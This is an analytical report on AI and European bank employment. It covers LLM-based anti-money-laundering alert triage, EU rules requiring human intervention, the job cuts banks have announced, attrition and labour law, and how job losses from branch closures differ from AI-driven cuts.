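Tests suggest that AI is better at documenting a case than at deciding it. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) had a language model sort artificial alerts into those to dismiss, monitor or escalate. The model had to cite evidence for each important claim, and 98% of its citations were valid. But its F1 score for choosing which alerts to escalate was only 0.62 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alerts needing escalation that the model caught with the share of its escalations that were right. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss 38% of the alerts it should have escalated.

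The researchers also changed key facts, such as removing a link to a high-risk business partner, to see whether the recommendation and its explanation changed to match. The system scored 0.76 on this measure. Even when every citation is correct, an analyst still has to check whether the conclusion follows from the cited evidence.

Results also depend on which model a bank chooses. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tracing stolen cryptocurrency in 24 real cases. In the largest case, the models' submissions were about equally precise, but the models differed greatly in how much of the trail they kept and how much computing they used.

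Investigators often spend several hours writing the report's narrative, according to *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents that drafts it. Much of the work is copying facts from separate programs and spreadsheets, which agents do well.

Fewer alerts may not mean much less work, because reports also take time. Suppose a bank spends half an hour on each of 1,000 alerts, and 50 of them lead to reports that take another four hours each. The total is 700 hours. If a better monitoring system cuts alerts by 60% but finds twice as many real cases, as HSBC's did in commercial banking, staff spend 200 hours on 400 alerts and 400 hours on 100 reports. The total falls by only 14%, to 600 hours. If the system found four times as many real cases, as HSBC's almost did in retail banking, the total would rise to 1,000 hours.

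Language models change this result because they reduce the time needed to write reports. If agents halved that time, the bank with 100 reports would need 400 hours, 43% fewer than at the start. A monitoring system that HSBC has had since 2021 can therefore save more labour now than it did then.

Banks may also send more reports if each one is cheaper to produce. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a suspicious payment but loses little by reporting a harmless one. The Court of Audit found that the Dutch intelligence unit doesn't assess the quality of the reports it receives and doesn't know which ones it has dealt with. More reports would keep compliance staff busy but might not help the police.

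### An example with 100,000 alerts

The following figures are illustrative. A bank receives 100,000 monitoring alerts a year, of which 95% are false positives, and an analyst spends 30 minutes on each alert. Reviewing them all takes 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. The bank introduces AI that closes half of the false alerts without a person seeing them. The last column shows the case where the AI also closes 1% of the true alerts.

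| | No AI | AI closes half of the false alerts | AI also closes 1% of the true alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts left for analysts | 100,000 | 52,500 | 52,450 |
| Hours of work | 50,000 | 26,250 | 26,225 |
| Full-time jobs | 31.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| True cases that nobody sees | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The AI saves 23,750 hours, or almost 15 jobs. The errors barely affect the hours saved, so the bank's accounts would look equally good without them. But 50 customers who should have been investigated were not. At the 2% error rate that Huyut found for sanctions alerts, the number would be 100.

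The bank would also struggle to notice the missed cases, because only 50 of the 47,550 alerts it closed automatically are true, or about one in 950. If analysts re-checked a random sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about one true case, and about 35% of the time they would find none. A sample of 5,000 would take 2,500 hours to check, roughly a tenth of the time saved. It would contain about five true cases on average but could easily contain three or eight by chance, so the bank would still have only a rough idea of its error rate.

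The saving also depends on the bank letting the AI close alerts without human review. If an analyst must spend ten minutes confirming each closure, the 47,500 false alerts take about 7,900 hours, and the saving falls from 15 jobs to 10.

### Liability and missed cases

These difficulties are the main reason to think that compliance cannot shrink much. A bank remains liable for what its software does. In July 2026, DNB fined CCV, a Dutch payment company, €2.65 million because its monitoring system had not worked properly for a long time and staff had not investigated its alerts sufficiently (DNB, 2026). A compliance officer who lets AI close alerts takes the blame if it closes the wrong ones, but the bank keeps the salary savings.

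The size of the penalty matters too. Dutch banks' AML costs of €1.4 billion a year, spread over 13,000 staff, come to about €108,000 per job, including any spending on systems. ING's €775 million settlement would have paid for about 7,200 of these jobs for a year, and remembering it probably makes banks cautious about cutting too far. Smaller fines are a weaker deterrent. ABN AMRO's €8.5 million fine in July 2026 equals about 79 jobs for a year, and a large bank could save more than that every year by automating its alerts. But the repairs that supervisors demand afterwards can cost far more than the fine.

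Criminals launder an estimated €15 billion to €20 billion a year in the Netherlands, but the Dutch Court of Audit found that the results of the country's anti-money-laundering policy were largely unknown. Without a reliable count of missed cases, a bank can't easily prove to its supervisor that 10,000 people and an AI system do the job as well as 13,000 people did.

The same lack of data also weakens the case for keeping the staff, because nobody can show that they catch most of the crime. ABN AMRO's fine concerned checks on high-risk customers in 2023 and 2024. According to DNB (2026), the bank often accepted customers' explanations without verifying them, and closed investigations when essential information was missing. It had many people working on such checks at the time. An AI agent that always compares customers' explanations with company records, as van der Molen proposed, might have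 prevented some of these failures.

AI can also reduce human error indirectly by giving analysts more time. Suppose the analysts in the example wrongly close 3% of the 5,000 true alerts, or 150. With AI, 50 are wrongly closed before the analysts see them. If the lighter workload lets the analysts cut their own error rate to 2%, they wrongly close another 99, for a total of 149, which is no worse than before. This requires them to spend some of the saved time on more careful reviews. If the bank uses all of it to cut jobs instead, the analysts' error rate stays at 3% and the total rises to about 199.

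#### The bunq ruling

Dutch banks have some legal support for relying on data instead of questioning customers. The online bank bunq used AI to define a "regular user profile" with a low risk of money laundering. It assumed new retail customers would fit this profile and asked them questions only if their behaviour later departed from it. DNB objected that bunq did not know the purpose of an account until it had watched the customer's transactions, and that a single profile made proper monitoring impossible.

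In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, rejected both objections. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, the tribunal reasoned that the law requires a bank to know enough to assess the risk but doesn't prescribe how it gets that information. The tribunal also allowed bunq to update corporate customers' files using information it already had. ING's plan to answer most KYC questions from existing data relies on a similar idea.

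According to DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), however, the tribunal agreed with DNB that bunq had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from, to identify the real owners of companies, and to check politicians and other prominent people thoroughly enough. These tasks are harder to do from a statistical profile, and they concern the customers who take up most of an analyst's time.

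DNB later fined bunq €2.6 million for not properly following up alerts about four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. In some cases bunq could not explain why it had reported one transaction but not a similar one. Bunq appealed in November 2025, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). So a bank may use data to decide which customers need attention, but it still needs enough capacity to investigate them.

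### The EU rules from July 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027 and replace much of the national law that the Dutch tribunal interpreted. Its Article 76 allows banks to use automated systems and AI for customer due diligence. But any resulting decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to check the customer more or less strictly, must be "subject to meaningful human intervention", as Huyut quotes it. The customer can also ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

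This goes further than the AI Act's credit rules, which don't require a person for each decision. On a strict reading, it would also affect onboarding that takes less than a minute, because accepting a customer is one of the listed decisions.

The number of jobs the requirement protects depends on what counts as "meaningful". If a bank accepts 100,000 customers a year and an employee spends two minutes on each, the work requires about two full-time employees. At 20 minutes each, it requires 21. After the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, a bank would be unwise to assume that quickly clicking "approve" is enough.

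It is less clear whether the rule covers closing an alert. A bank that closes one keeps the customer, but may not regard this as a decision about the relationship. Huyut points out that if the rule does cover it, AI that sends fewer alerts to people also removes human intervention from the ones it closes. Huyut therefore recommends that people check a sample of the closed alerts, since any missed criminals will be among them. In the example with 100,000 alerts, the bank would keep most of the saving if people checked only a sample, but not if the rule required a person to consider every alert.

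The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will settle some of these details. On 3 June 2026 it published draft guidelines on how banks must monitor customers after accepting them, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. It took comments on the draft until 3 September (AMLA, 2026). AMLA will also take over from national authorities such as DNB in supervising selected institutions. The Court of Audit expects this to happen in 2028.

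AMLA must also write guidelines on banks' internal controls, including the staff they assign to compliance, according to Arendt's *Regulation on the prevention of the use of the financial system*. The guidelines must reflect a bank's size, risks and complexity. They could affect job numbers more than the rule on human intervention, because a supervisor can use them to argue that a compliance department has become too small even if a person signs off every decision.

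## What banks have announced, and how saved work becomes fewer jobs

Supervisors can object if a compliance department becomes too small, but each bank decides for itself how many posts to cut. Several large banks have announced numbers, which provide a first check on Morgan Stanley's forecast.

### The announced plans

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO has the best-documented plan. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, ABN AMRO (2025) said it would have 5,200 fewer full-time equivalent staff in 2028 than in 2024, a cut of about a fifth according to DutchNews.nl's *ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs in latest banking sector shake-up*. Barclays announced its cuts with its results in October 2026, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). The NatWest figures come from Norman's *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze* (2026),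 and the UniCredit and HSBC figures come from eFinancialCareers' account of the May note. A dash marks a detail missing from these accounts.

| Bank | Cut | Functions named | Deadline | Method | Part given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABN AMRO | 5,200 FTE, about 20% of staff | Operations | 2028 | About half by attrition | One of several means, with fewer legal entities and new systems |
| Barclays | 5,000 jobs, 5% of staff | Support functions such as developers (60%) | End of 2026 | – | "The icing on the cake" |
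| HSBC (unconfirmed) | 20,000 jobs, about 10% of staff | – | – | – | Reportedly the main means |
| ING, Netherlands only | 950 jobs, 7% of Dutch staff | – | End of 2026 | – | – |
| NatWest | 1,400 jobs, about 2% of staff | – | Already gone by autumn 2026 | About a quarter through the sale of a business | – |
| Standard Chartered | 7,000 jobs, 15% of central functions | Central functions | 2030 | – | Investment replaces some staff |
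| UniCredit | Back office to fall from 50% to 25% of staff | Back office | – | – | Cuts costs by 1% a year, with other technology |

HSBC's figure is the least certain. eFinancialCareers calls it a commitment but cites no announcement by the bank, and other reports described a plan still under study.

The Standard Chartered row combines Cameron's report of 7,000 cuts over four years with the 15% figure from eFinancialCareers. If both describe the same plan, the bank has about 47,000 people in central functions. Cameron dated the announcement to September 2026, but Norman's *From mild to wild* (2026) had already discussed it in June and dated it to May.

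Sources also disagree about what Barclays' 60% refers to. EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) argued that it referred to "related actions", not a share of the job cuts. But Reuters, the stronger source, reported that the finance director, Anna Cross, told journalists it was a share of the cuts.

#### Do the functions match the forecast?

The cuts banks have announced mostly fit the forecast, but the banks describe them in very general terms. Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, said the cuts were "primarily related to operational and functional roles that service our business", according to Norman's *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (2026). eFinancialCareers reported that the cost programme at BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, concentrates on support staff. None of these banks singles out risk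 management. The only example Barclays gave of support staff was developers, so its plan fits the forecast best if central services are defined broadly enough to include them.

Compliance appears mainly in the Dutch plans. According to press reports, ABN AMRO plans to cut 35% of its staff in customer service, operations and AML checks, although the bank's release doesn't split the cuts by function. These three functions would have to employ 57% of the bank's staff for a 35% cut in them alone to reduce the total by 20%. That is a high share, so other departments will probably shrink too.

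Banks are also cutting some front-office jobs. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that HSBC would cut the number of financial advisers in its British wealth business by 70%, as part of a push to serve affluent clients with AI, according to Cameron. Advisers bring in revenue, so by the forecast's reasoning they should be among the safer staff.

#### How many of the jobs are in Europe?

The numbers in the table total about 39,600 jobs, nearly a fifth of the 212,000 in Morgan Stanley's January forecast. But HSBC and Standard Chartered account for 27,000 of them, or 68%, and both do most of their business in Asia. Without them, the total is about 12,600, or 6% of the forecast. Some of Barclays' 5,000 will also be outside Europe, though DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026) noted that the bank had given no regional breakdown.

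In February 2025 Germany's Commerzbank said it would cut 3,900 jobs by the end of 2027, 3,300 of them in Germany. It expected its total staff to remain at about 36,700, because it would hire elsewhere, including at its Polish subsidiary, mBank.

#### How fast are the cuts?

If the cuts are spread evenly over five years, Morgan Stanley's low case is a loss of 2% of staff a year and its high case 4%. ABN AMRO plans to cut about 5% a year between 2024 and 2028, and Barclays is cutting 5% in 2026. ING's Dutch cuts come to nearly 4% a year, while NatWest is closer to the low case. DutchNews.nl reported that ASN Bank, a smaller Dutch lender, plans to cut 25% of its staff to save €80 million a year.

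Most of these banks are therefore cutting jobs at least as fast as the forecast requires. But large cuts are more likely to be reported, so these banks are probably cutting faster than the average lender. They may also keep up this pace for only a year or two.

### From saved hours to fewer posts

If AI saves 20% of the work in a department of 100 people, the bank needs 20 fewer people for the same output. It can choose not to replace people who leave, pay older employees to retire early, move people to other departments or dismiss them. It can also keep all 100 and have them do more. The pass-through from saved work to fewer jobs depends on how the bank combines these options.

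Moving back-office staff into other jobs reduces a bank's total headcount when they replace people who are leaving. If ten clerks take over the jobs of ten retiring advisers, the bank ends up with ten fewer employees without dismissing anyone. If the clerks move into newly created jobs, the back office shrinks but total headcount stays the same.

If AI is the only cause of the announced cuts, banks plan to turn most of the work it saves into job losses. A 30% rise in productivity lets a bank do the same work with 23% less labour. Standard Chartered's 15% cut in central functions equals about two-thirds of that saving, and a 35% cut at ABN AMRO would exceed it. ABN AMRO must therefore expect a larger gain from AI or have other reasons to cut, such as the end of its anti-money-laundering backlog.

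New work can absorb the time that AI saves. In December 2026 HSBC's chief information officer, Stuart Riley, ordered the bank's entire technology workforce to focus on resilience to cyberattacks, according to a Sky News report cited in Butcher's *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas*. For now, any time that coding agents save these developers will go into security. Butcher also cited a Financial Times report that the cost of updating banks' security systems was wiping out their savings from AI.

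Barclays also expects its total costs to fall by much less than its gross efficiency savings. It forecasts more than £1.1 billion of these savings in 2027, but total costs of £18.4 billion, only £100 million less than in 2026, EconoTimes reported. Higher pay, investment and growth presumably account for most of the difference.

Dismissing people costs money at first. Barclays spent £201 million on "structural cost actions" in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to spend about £300 million more in the fourth. If all of this went on cutting the remaining 4,000 jobs, it would come to £125,000 per job. The real figure is probably lower, because such charges usually cover other measures too. Even at £125,000, the bank would recover the cost of removing a £60,000-a-year post in about two years.

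Banks tend to prefer to talk about redeployment. In April 2026 Vim Maru, who runs Barclays' British retail bank, compared AI to the cash machine, saying that when cash machines arrived, banks found other work for their staff instead of dismissing them. Ingham recalled this six months later in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* (2026). Some of the people affected may still find other jobs at Barclays, but the 5,000 job cuts are a reduction in headcount, which redeployment has not been enough to prevent.

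A bank can also cut too far and have to hire again. The best-known European case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, which had used AI to reduce its customer-service workforce. It began recruiting people for that work again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna is a weak guide to back-office work at large lenders, because customers notice a poor chatbot at once, while a badly checked loan file may cause no trouble for years.

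### Can attrition do it alone?

Morgan Stanley's analysts think banks can avoid most dismissals. They wrote in May that the ageing workforce could "roll off organically over the next five years through natural attrition alone" and called this an "execution-free cost opportunity", according to eFinancialCareers. By their figures, 27% of European banks' staff are over 50 and only 15% are under 30.

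Retirement alone would not be enough at the average bank. If the 27% are spread evenly between the ages of 50 and 65, and everybody retires at 65, a third of them will retire within five years. That is 9% of all staff, slightly below the low case. The real share is probably smaller, because many people leave banking before 60 and the pension age in several countries is above 65.

If another 4% of staff resign or leave for other reasons each year, about 29 of every 100 posts become vacant over five years. The bank could then reach the low case by leaving a third of these vacancies unfilled, and the high case by leaving about two-thirds unfilled. On these assumptions, the total number of departures is probably large enough to reach either case.

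But vacancies arise all over the bank. If half the staff work in central services and leave at the same rate as everyone else, only 14 or 15 of the 29 vacancies are in those departments. That is enough to cover a cut of ten posts. If the bank cut 20, at least five people would have to change departments, retire early or lose their jobs, even if it hired nobody in central services for five years.

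#### Who is close to retirement?

Morgan Stanley's age figures include retail banking staff, and the public accounts of the note do not break them down by function. The people closest to retirement may often work outside the departments that banks most want to shrink. Dutch banks hired many of their AML staff after the settlements of 2018 and 2021, so these employees are probably younger than average. Many software developers are probably younger too. Older staff are likely to include people who understand a 30-year-old payments system, and the bank may need them until it has replaced that system.

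Few staff at service centres in Kraków or Pune are likely to be near retirement. But if they change employers often, a bank can still shrink a centre quickly by not replacing those who leave.

Banks also differ a great deal in how old their staff are:

| Banks | Morgan Stanley's figure | Share of staff who would retire in five years |
|---|---|---|
| European average | 27% over 50 | 9% |
| French banks | Nearly 20% over 55 | About 10% |
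| Some Italian banks, such as Banco BPM | 60% past 50 | About 20% |

The last column again assumes an even spread of ages up to 65. On these figures, Banco BPM might reach even the high case through retirement alone, if it could move remaining staff into the jobs it still needed to fill. At the Swiss bank UBS, 22% of staff are in their fifties, so it would have to rely more on resignations.

ABN AMRO's plan is a useful check on the analysts' claim, because the bank knows its own staff. It expects about half of its 5,200 cuts to come from attrition. Those departures equal 10% of its workforce over four years, or about 12.5% over five years at the same pace. That rate supports the claim for the low case but not for the high one.

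Calling attrition "execution-free" is too optimistic. A bank that relies on it cannot choose who leaves, and the employees with the best prospects elsewhere tend to go first. The bank must also retrain staff who move into other roles. Attrition spares current employees, but it means the bank hires fewer new people, many of whom would have been young.

### Works councils and collective agreements

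When a bank cannot cut enough jobs through attrition, the law affects how quickly it can dismiss staff and how much it has to pay. Under the EU's Collective Redundancies Directive, an employer planning large-scale dismissals must consult employees' representatives with the aim of reaching an agreement, though the representatives have no veto. The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days later.

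German employees have stronger rights through their works council, the body they elect to represent them inside a company. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council can insist on negotiations over a major restructuring. If these fail, a conciliation board can impose a social plan, usually with severance pay, though it cannot forbid the restructuring. The council also has a say in software that can monitor employees' performance, such as a system that records how long each clerk takes to check an AI-written file. It can therefore influence how a bank introduces AI well before the bank cuts any jobs.

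In the Netherlands, a works council has the right to advise on a reorganisation and can go to court if the bank disregards its advice. Employers making compulsory redundancies generally have to spread them across age groups among people with interchangeable jobs. A Dutch bank therefore cannot dismiss only its over-50s, but it can offer them money to leave, which helps to explain why banks like voluntary schemes. ABN AMRO has promised a social plan with financial support and help in finding new work.

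Agreements with unions may raise severance pay or add retraining or a period without compulsory dismissals. Italian banks finance a fund that supports employees who leave several years before their pension begins, and unions often ask for new hires in return. If a bank hires one young person for every two employees who retire early, its headcount falls by half the number of departures.

These rules are unlikely to prevent the low case, because five years leave plenty of time for negotiation and voluntary departures. They would matter more in the high case, where banks would need more dismissals and each dismissal would reduce the saving.

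#### The British rules from January 2027

Employers in Britain have a reason to cut jobs before January 2027, when the limit on compensation for unfair dismissal, currently about £124,000, disappears. Butcher reports that six lawyers told Reuters of a "sharp increase" in financial services job cuts before Christmas. Barclays' remaining 4,000 cuts fall in the same period.

The new rule probably explains little of the Barclays plan. The bank had already cut 1,000 jobs in the first half of the year, and it can still make people redundant after January if it has a fair reason and follows the proper procedure. Unlimited compensation matters most for bankers with large bonuses, who could claim millions, but Barclays is mainly cutting support staff. The rule may well affect the timing of other cuts, though. If British banks bring dismissals forward from 2027, the decline will look faster in the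 2026 figures than it is.

### How much is due to AI?

Unite, a trade union that represents bank workers, accused Barclays of using AI as an "excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". Its general secretary, Sharon Graham, said employers should retrain people so that they stay in work as technology changes. Cameron reported that employers in the United States cited AI for 21% of job cuts announced up to September 2026, more than any other reason.

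Barclays' history supports the union's suspicion. The bank cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Late that year it was considering up to 2,000 further cuts, mainly back-office roles at Barclays Execution Services, a group company, according to Fortune (2023). When Unite criticised 900 British job losses at the time, the bank said it was removing layers of management and improving its "technology and automation capabilities", according to Finextra. Generative AI was too new in banks to have caused much of this, so Barclays can evidently cut thousands of jobs, many of them in the back office, without it.

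In May 2026 Venkatakrishnan said that AI's "fundamental impact" was coming but that he did not see it yet. By the autumn he said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains", Norman reported, though he also called it "the icing on the cake, not the cake".

These last two remarks can both be true. Barclays has spent years standardising its data and aligning its systems, and an AI agent can only complete a task if it can reach the records it needs. AI may therefore produce most of the new savings now while still depending on that earlier work. If the bank needed both to remove a post, it cannot sensibly attribute the cut to only one of them.

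The case for AI as a cause is strongest for developers. DIGIT reported that Cross said there would be "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". Coding agents can already do much of a developer's work. The case is weaker for the customer-facing jobs she mentioned. Better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, but that technology could include an ordinary banking app as well as a chatbot. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Cameron it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because Barclays was also reducing costs and modernising its technology more widely.

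Barclays replied to Unite that it is investing £150 million in its employees' skills by 2030. That is about £1,500 for each of its roughly 100,000 employees, spread over several years. It would pay for courses in using AI tools, but hardly for retraining thousands of payments clerks as software engineers.

Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, argued almost the opposite of Unite. He said the cuts were not about reducing costs but about replacing "in some cases, lower-value human capital" with financial capital and investment, according to Norman and to Bilanz's *Banken bereiten den Boden für massiven Personalabbau vor* (2026). He later apologised for the wording. If he is right, the bank will spend part of the saving from cutting the 7,000 posts on technology.

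Executives who want to impress investors with AI's savings also have a reason to play down its effect on jobs, because employees and politicians may resent a bank that replaces people with software. Norman recalled that on the day of Winters' announcement, another bank chief told journalists over lunch that AI had not materially affected jobs.

Some of the announced cuts may be jobs that move to a new owner rather than disappear. About a quarter of NatWest's cuts came from the sale of Mentor, a consultancy. If that means a quarter of the year's 1,400 cuts, about 350 jobs left NatWest's headcount but may continue under the new owner. The 1,400 figure also excludes the staff of Evelyn Partners, a wealth manager that NatWest took over, so it does not show the change in the group's total workforce. ABN AMRO is similarly selling its consumer lender, Alfam, to Rabobank and buying another Dutch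 bank, NIBC. Its net figure of 5,200 could include Alfam's employees, whose work will continue at Rabobank whatever happens with AI.

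## How job losses from branch closures differ

In January, Morgan Stanley attributed its forecast of 212,000 job losses to branch closures as well as AI. Banks were closing branches long before they had language models, and closures remove jobs differently from software that speeds up office work.

### Why banks close branches

Many of a branch's costs stay the same however many people visit. Suppose a branch spends €210,000 a year on premises, security and equipment, and employs six people at €65,000 each. With 40,000 visits a year, each visit costs the bank €15. Customers start paying bills and checking balances on their phones, and visits fall to 20,000. The bank cuts two posts, but the cost per visit still rises to €23.50. When visits fall to 10,000, the branch still needs at least three people to open safely, so each visit costs more than €40. The bank closes the branch and expects the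 remaining customers to use the app, the telephone or a branch in the next town.

Half of this branch's jobs went before it closed. Falling visits can therefore reduce staff even in branches that stay open.

Banks usually explain closures by pointing to customers' move to digital banking. Santander says that its British customers now make 96% of their transactions digitally and that branch transactions have fallen sharply since 2019, according to Which?'s *Santander to close 40 branches in 2026*. Three-quarters of British account holders used a mobile banking app in the year to 2024, according to HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026).

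But closures also reduce visits. 40% of members surveyed by the consumer organisation Which? had lost access to their local branch in the previous five years. Some of these people will have started using an app because they had no branch left, and their bank can then cite the growth of digital banking as a reason to close more branches.

Mergers also cause branch closures, because two banks that merge often have branches on the same street and need only one. In Spain, the collapse of the property market and the rescue of local savings banks led to many mergers, and the country lost more branches than any other in the EU.

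### Branches and staff since 2008

The ECB, which collects the main statistics, counts all of a bank's physical locations in a country as "offices", including some that are not branches. Saravia and Desouza (2025) give the series for today's 27 EU members up to 2024 in *Banking in Europe*, a yearbook of the European Banking Federation. The 2025 figures come from the ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026) and, for staff, from SigmaLive's *Cyprus banks cut 4,634 jobs and close 370 branches in ten years*. The last column shows total bank staff divided by the number of branches.

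| End of year | Branches in the EU | Bank staff in the EU | Staff per branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 226,000 | 2.79 million | 12.3 |
| 2017 | 174,000 | 2.37 million | 13.6 |
| 2022 | 133,000 | 2.15 million | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 127,000 | 2.19 million | 17.3 |
| 2025 | 123,000 | 2.13 million | 17.3 |

The EU lost about 103,000 bank branches, or 46% of the total, in 17 years. About 90% of those closures had happened by the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Almost all of the fall in staff numbers also came before then, so language models can have caused very little of it.

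Branch closures have slowed. The number of branches fell by about 5% a year between 2017 and 2022, but by 2.5% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. The ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2025) reported small increases in staff numbers in both 2023 and 2024 and suggested that the decline since 2008 had levelled off. Staff numbers fell again in 2025, by 0.8%.

The increase in 2024 may not have been real. A fall of 0.8% to 2.13 million implies that banks employed about 2.15 million people at the end of 2024, about 45,000 fewer than Saravia and Desouza's figure. The ECB has probably revised its data since they used it.

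Two other published figures are misleading. Saravia and Desouza write that the sector has lost about 115,000 employees since 2008, but their chart shows a fall of nearly 600,000 by 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banking sector* reports a fall of about 922,000 between 2010 and 2025, based on an analysis by the Italian bank union Fabi. Its 2010 figure of 3.05 million probably includes Britain, which has since left the EU. Saravia and Desouza's 2010 figure without Britain is 2.68 million, which makes the fall about 550,000.

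British closures began even earlier. The number of bank and building society branches fell from about 21,600 in 1986 to fewer than 6,900 in 2024, according to the Countryside Alliance (2026), a rural campaign group. Which? has counted 6,872 closures since January 2015 and says they amount to 69% of the network. That would leave about 3,100 of the branches open in 2015, so the two organisations must define the network differently.

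Which? counted 867 British branch closures in 2017, the peak, and still 662 in 2022. In August 2026, Wilson reported in *Bank branch closures* that 214 branches had closed so far that year and another 100 would close by the end of December. Lloyds accounts for many of the current closures. It plans to shut 245 branches in 2026 and 2027, according to Hilton and Walker's *Lloyds Banking Group to close more bank branches*, a 2024 article that MoneyWeek has kept up to date.

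### How many jobs go with a branch?

Between 2008 and 2024, the EU lost about six bank jobs for every branch that closed. Figures from Legran, Tuomikoski and Spitz, who work on the ECB's statistics, give a similar ratio of 6.4 for the euro area from 2008 to 2022. Both ratios divide the total fall in jobs by the total fall in branches, so they include job changes that branch closures didn't cause. Banks also cut clerks whose work they had automated and head-office staff they no longer needed after mergers, and they hired thousands of people for compliance, which offset some of the losses.

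The number of jobs lost per branch closed also varies widely between countries. According to Fabi's figures, Italy lost about 63,000 bank jobs and 14,449 branches between 2010 and 2025, or 4.4 jobs per branch. In Cyprus, the ratio was 12.5 between 2015 and 2025, because whole institutions disappeared along with their head offices.

Santander announced 44 British branch closures in early 2026, putting about 291 roles at risk, according to Particle.news' *UK Banks Map Out 2026 Branch Closures as Digital Use Surges*. That is 6.6 roles per branch. Some of these staff may move to other jobs at Santander, so fewer people should leave the bank.

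### What happened to the staff and the places

Published figures rarely show what happens to branch staff after a closure, so most of the evidence is indirect. Legran and colleagues found that banks in Latvia closed almost nine in ten of their offices between 2008 and 2022, but their staff fell by 56%. In Italy, the number of branches fell by 43% and staff by 20%. Many bank employees never worked in branches, and some branch staff probably moved to other work.

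Italian banks made many of their cuts through their early-retirement fund. By February 2025, a second fund had supported the hiring of nearly 42,000 people, mostly to replace older employees with younger ones, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Lando Maria Sileoni, who heads Fabi, credits these arrangements with keeping departures voluntary, but he negotiated many of them. Il Sole 24 Ore gives no separate figures for branch staff.

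Banks can also keep staff in an area without keeping a branch. Which? reports that Lloyds has "community bankers" who see customers in a private room at a local venue. In shared banking hubs, several banks use the same premises, and each usually sends a representative one day a week. If five banks each close a six-person branch and then share a hub, they replace 30 jobs with the equivalent of one full-time representative, plus the counter staff.

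A bank can move staff from closed branches to other jobs only if it has vacancies. At Lloyds, fewer than 5% of employees were leaving each year by September 2025, compared with 15% in the past, according to FStech. That leaves fewer openings for branch staff, and the openings may be in another city.

Research on the local effects of branch closures mostly concerns customers. *Access to Banking Services* (2026), the report of an independent review that Richard Lloyd chaired for the British government, concluded that the loss of in-person banking had caused "material and recurring" harm, including financial costs, stress and lost time. More than three million adults regularly rely on banking in person. According to some estimates in the review, about 40% of consumers had been unable to reach a local service after cutbacks, and nearly one in five of those, or about 8% of all consumers, could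 not do the banking they needed to do.

The loss of branches has been uneven. Almost 80% of the British population lived within three miles of a large provider's branch in 2025, down from 87% in 2022, according to HM Treasury. Coverage was much patchier in the countryside. According to Which?, nearly six million people live in the 55 parliamentary constituencies that have no branch.

None of this research measures how closures affect local employment. Six jobs are few even for a small town, so losing the service probably matters more to most residents than losing the jobs.

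### The two kinds of job loss compared

| | Branch closure | AI in central services |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Customers change how they bank | The bank changes how it does its own work |
| What the bank removes | A whole site, on a set date | Parts of many jobs, over months or years |
| Staff affected | Tellers, local advisers and branch managers | Processors, analysts, compliance staff and developers |
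| Location | Towns and suburbs across a country | Head offices and service centres, some of them abroad |
| What outsiders can see | The address and the closing date | Usually only a total for the whole bank |
| Special rules | Notice to customers and access to cash | Supervisors' requirements for risk management and compliance |

Employment law, including the duty to consult employees' representatives on large-scale dismissals, applies to both.

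Customers notice a branch closure immediately and can object to it. More than 18,000 members of the public responded to the British review. A bank that uses software to read payslips need not tell its customers, who may notice only that they get their mortgage sooner. The public therefore has precise figures for branches but very rough ones for central services.

#### Rules on closures

Banks in Britain decide for themselves how many branches to run. Guidance from the regulator, the FCA, requires them to analyse the effect of each closure and consider alternatives. Speaking for the Treasury, Rigby (2025) told Parliament in *Bank Services* that the FCA also expects banks to consult local people and organisations at least 12 weeks in advance and to have any replacement service ready.

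These rules protect access to cash better than they protect branches or jobs. Which? (2026) notes that the FCA's formal powers cover cash but not in-person banking. The FCA can delay a closure but cannot keep a branch open indefinitely. LINK, which runs the country's cash-machine network, assesses every closure and can recommend a banking hub. According to LINK's *Bank branches & Banking Hubs* (2025), it had counted 1,879 bank closures by March 2025 and recommended 225 hubs by May, or about one hub for every eight closures.

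On 16 November 2026 the government accepted the review's main recommendation and promised legislation on in-person banking. Under the review's proposal, the larger banks would have to find and fill gaps in their services. Pilots could start in 2027, and the rules would follow in 2028. The banks could fill many of the gaps with hubs, so the law may slow the loss of branch services without saving many branch jobs.

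Some banks have also promised to pause closures. *Natwest to pump £50m into branches after shuttering a thousand* (Norman, 2026) reports that NatWest, which has shut about a thousand branches, will close no more until at least 2029 and will spend £50 million on its network. Which? reports that Nationwide's pledge runs until 2030, HSBC's until 2027 and Barclays' only until the end of 2026.

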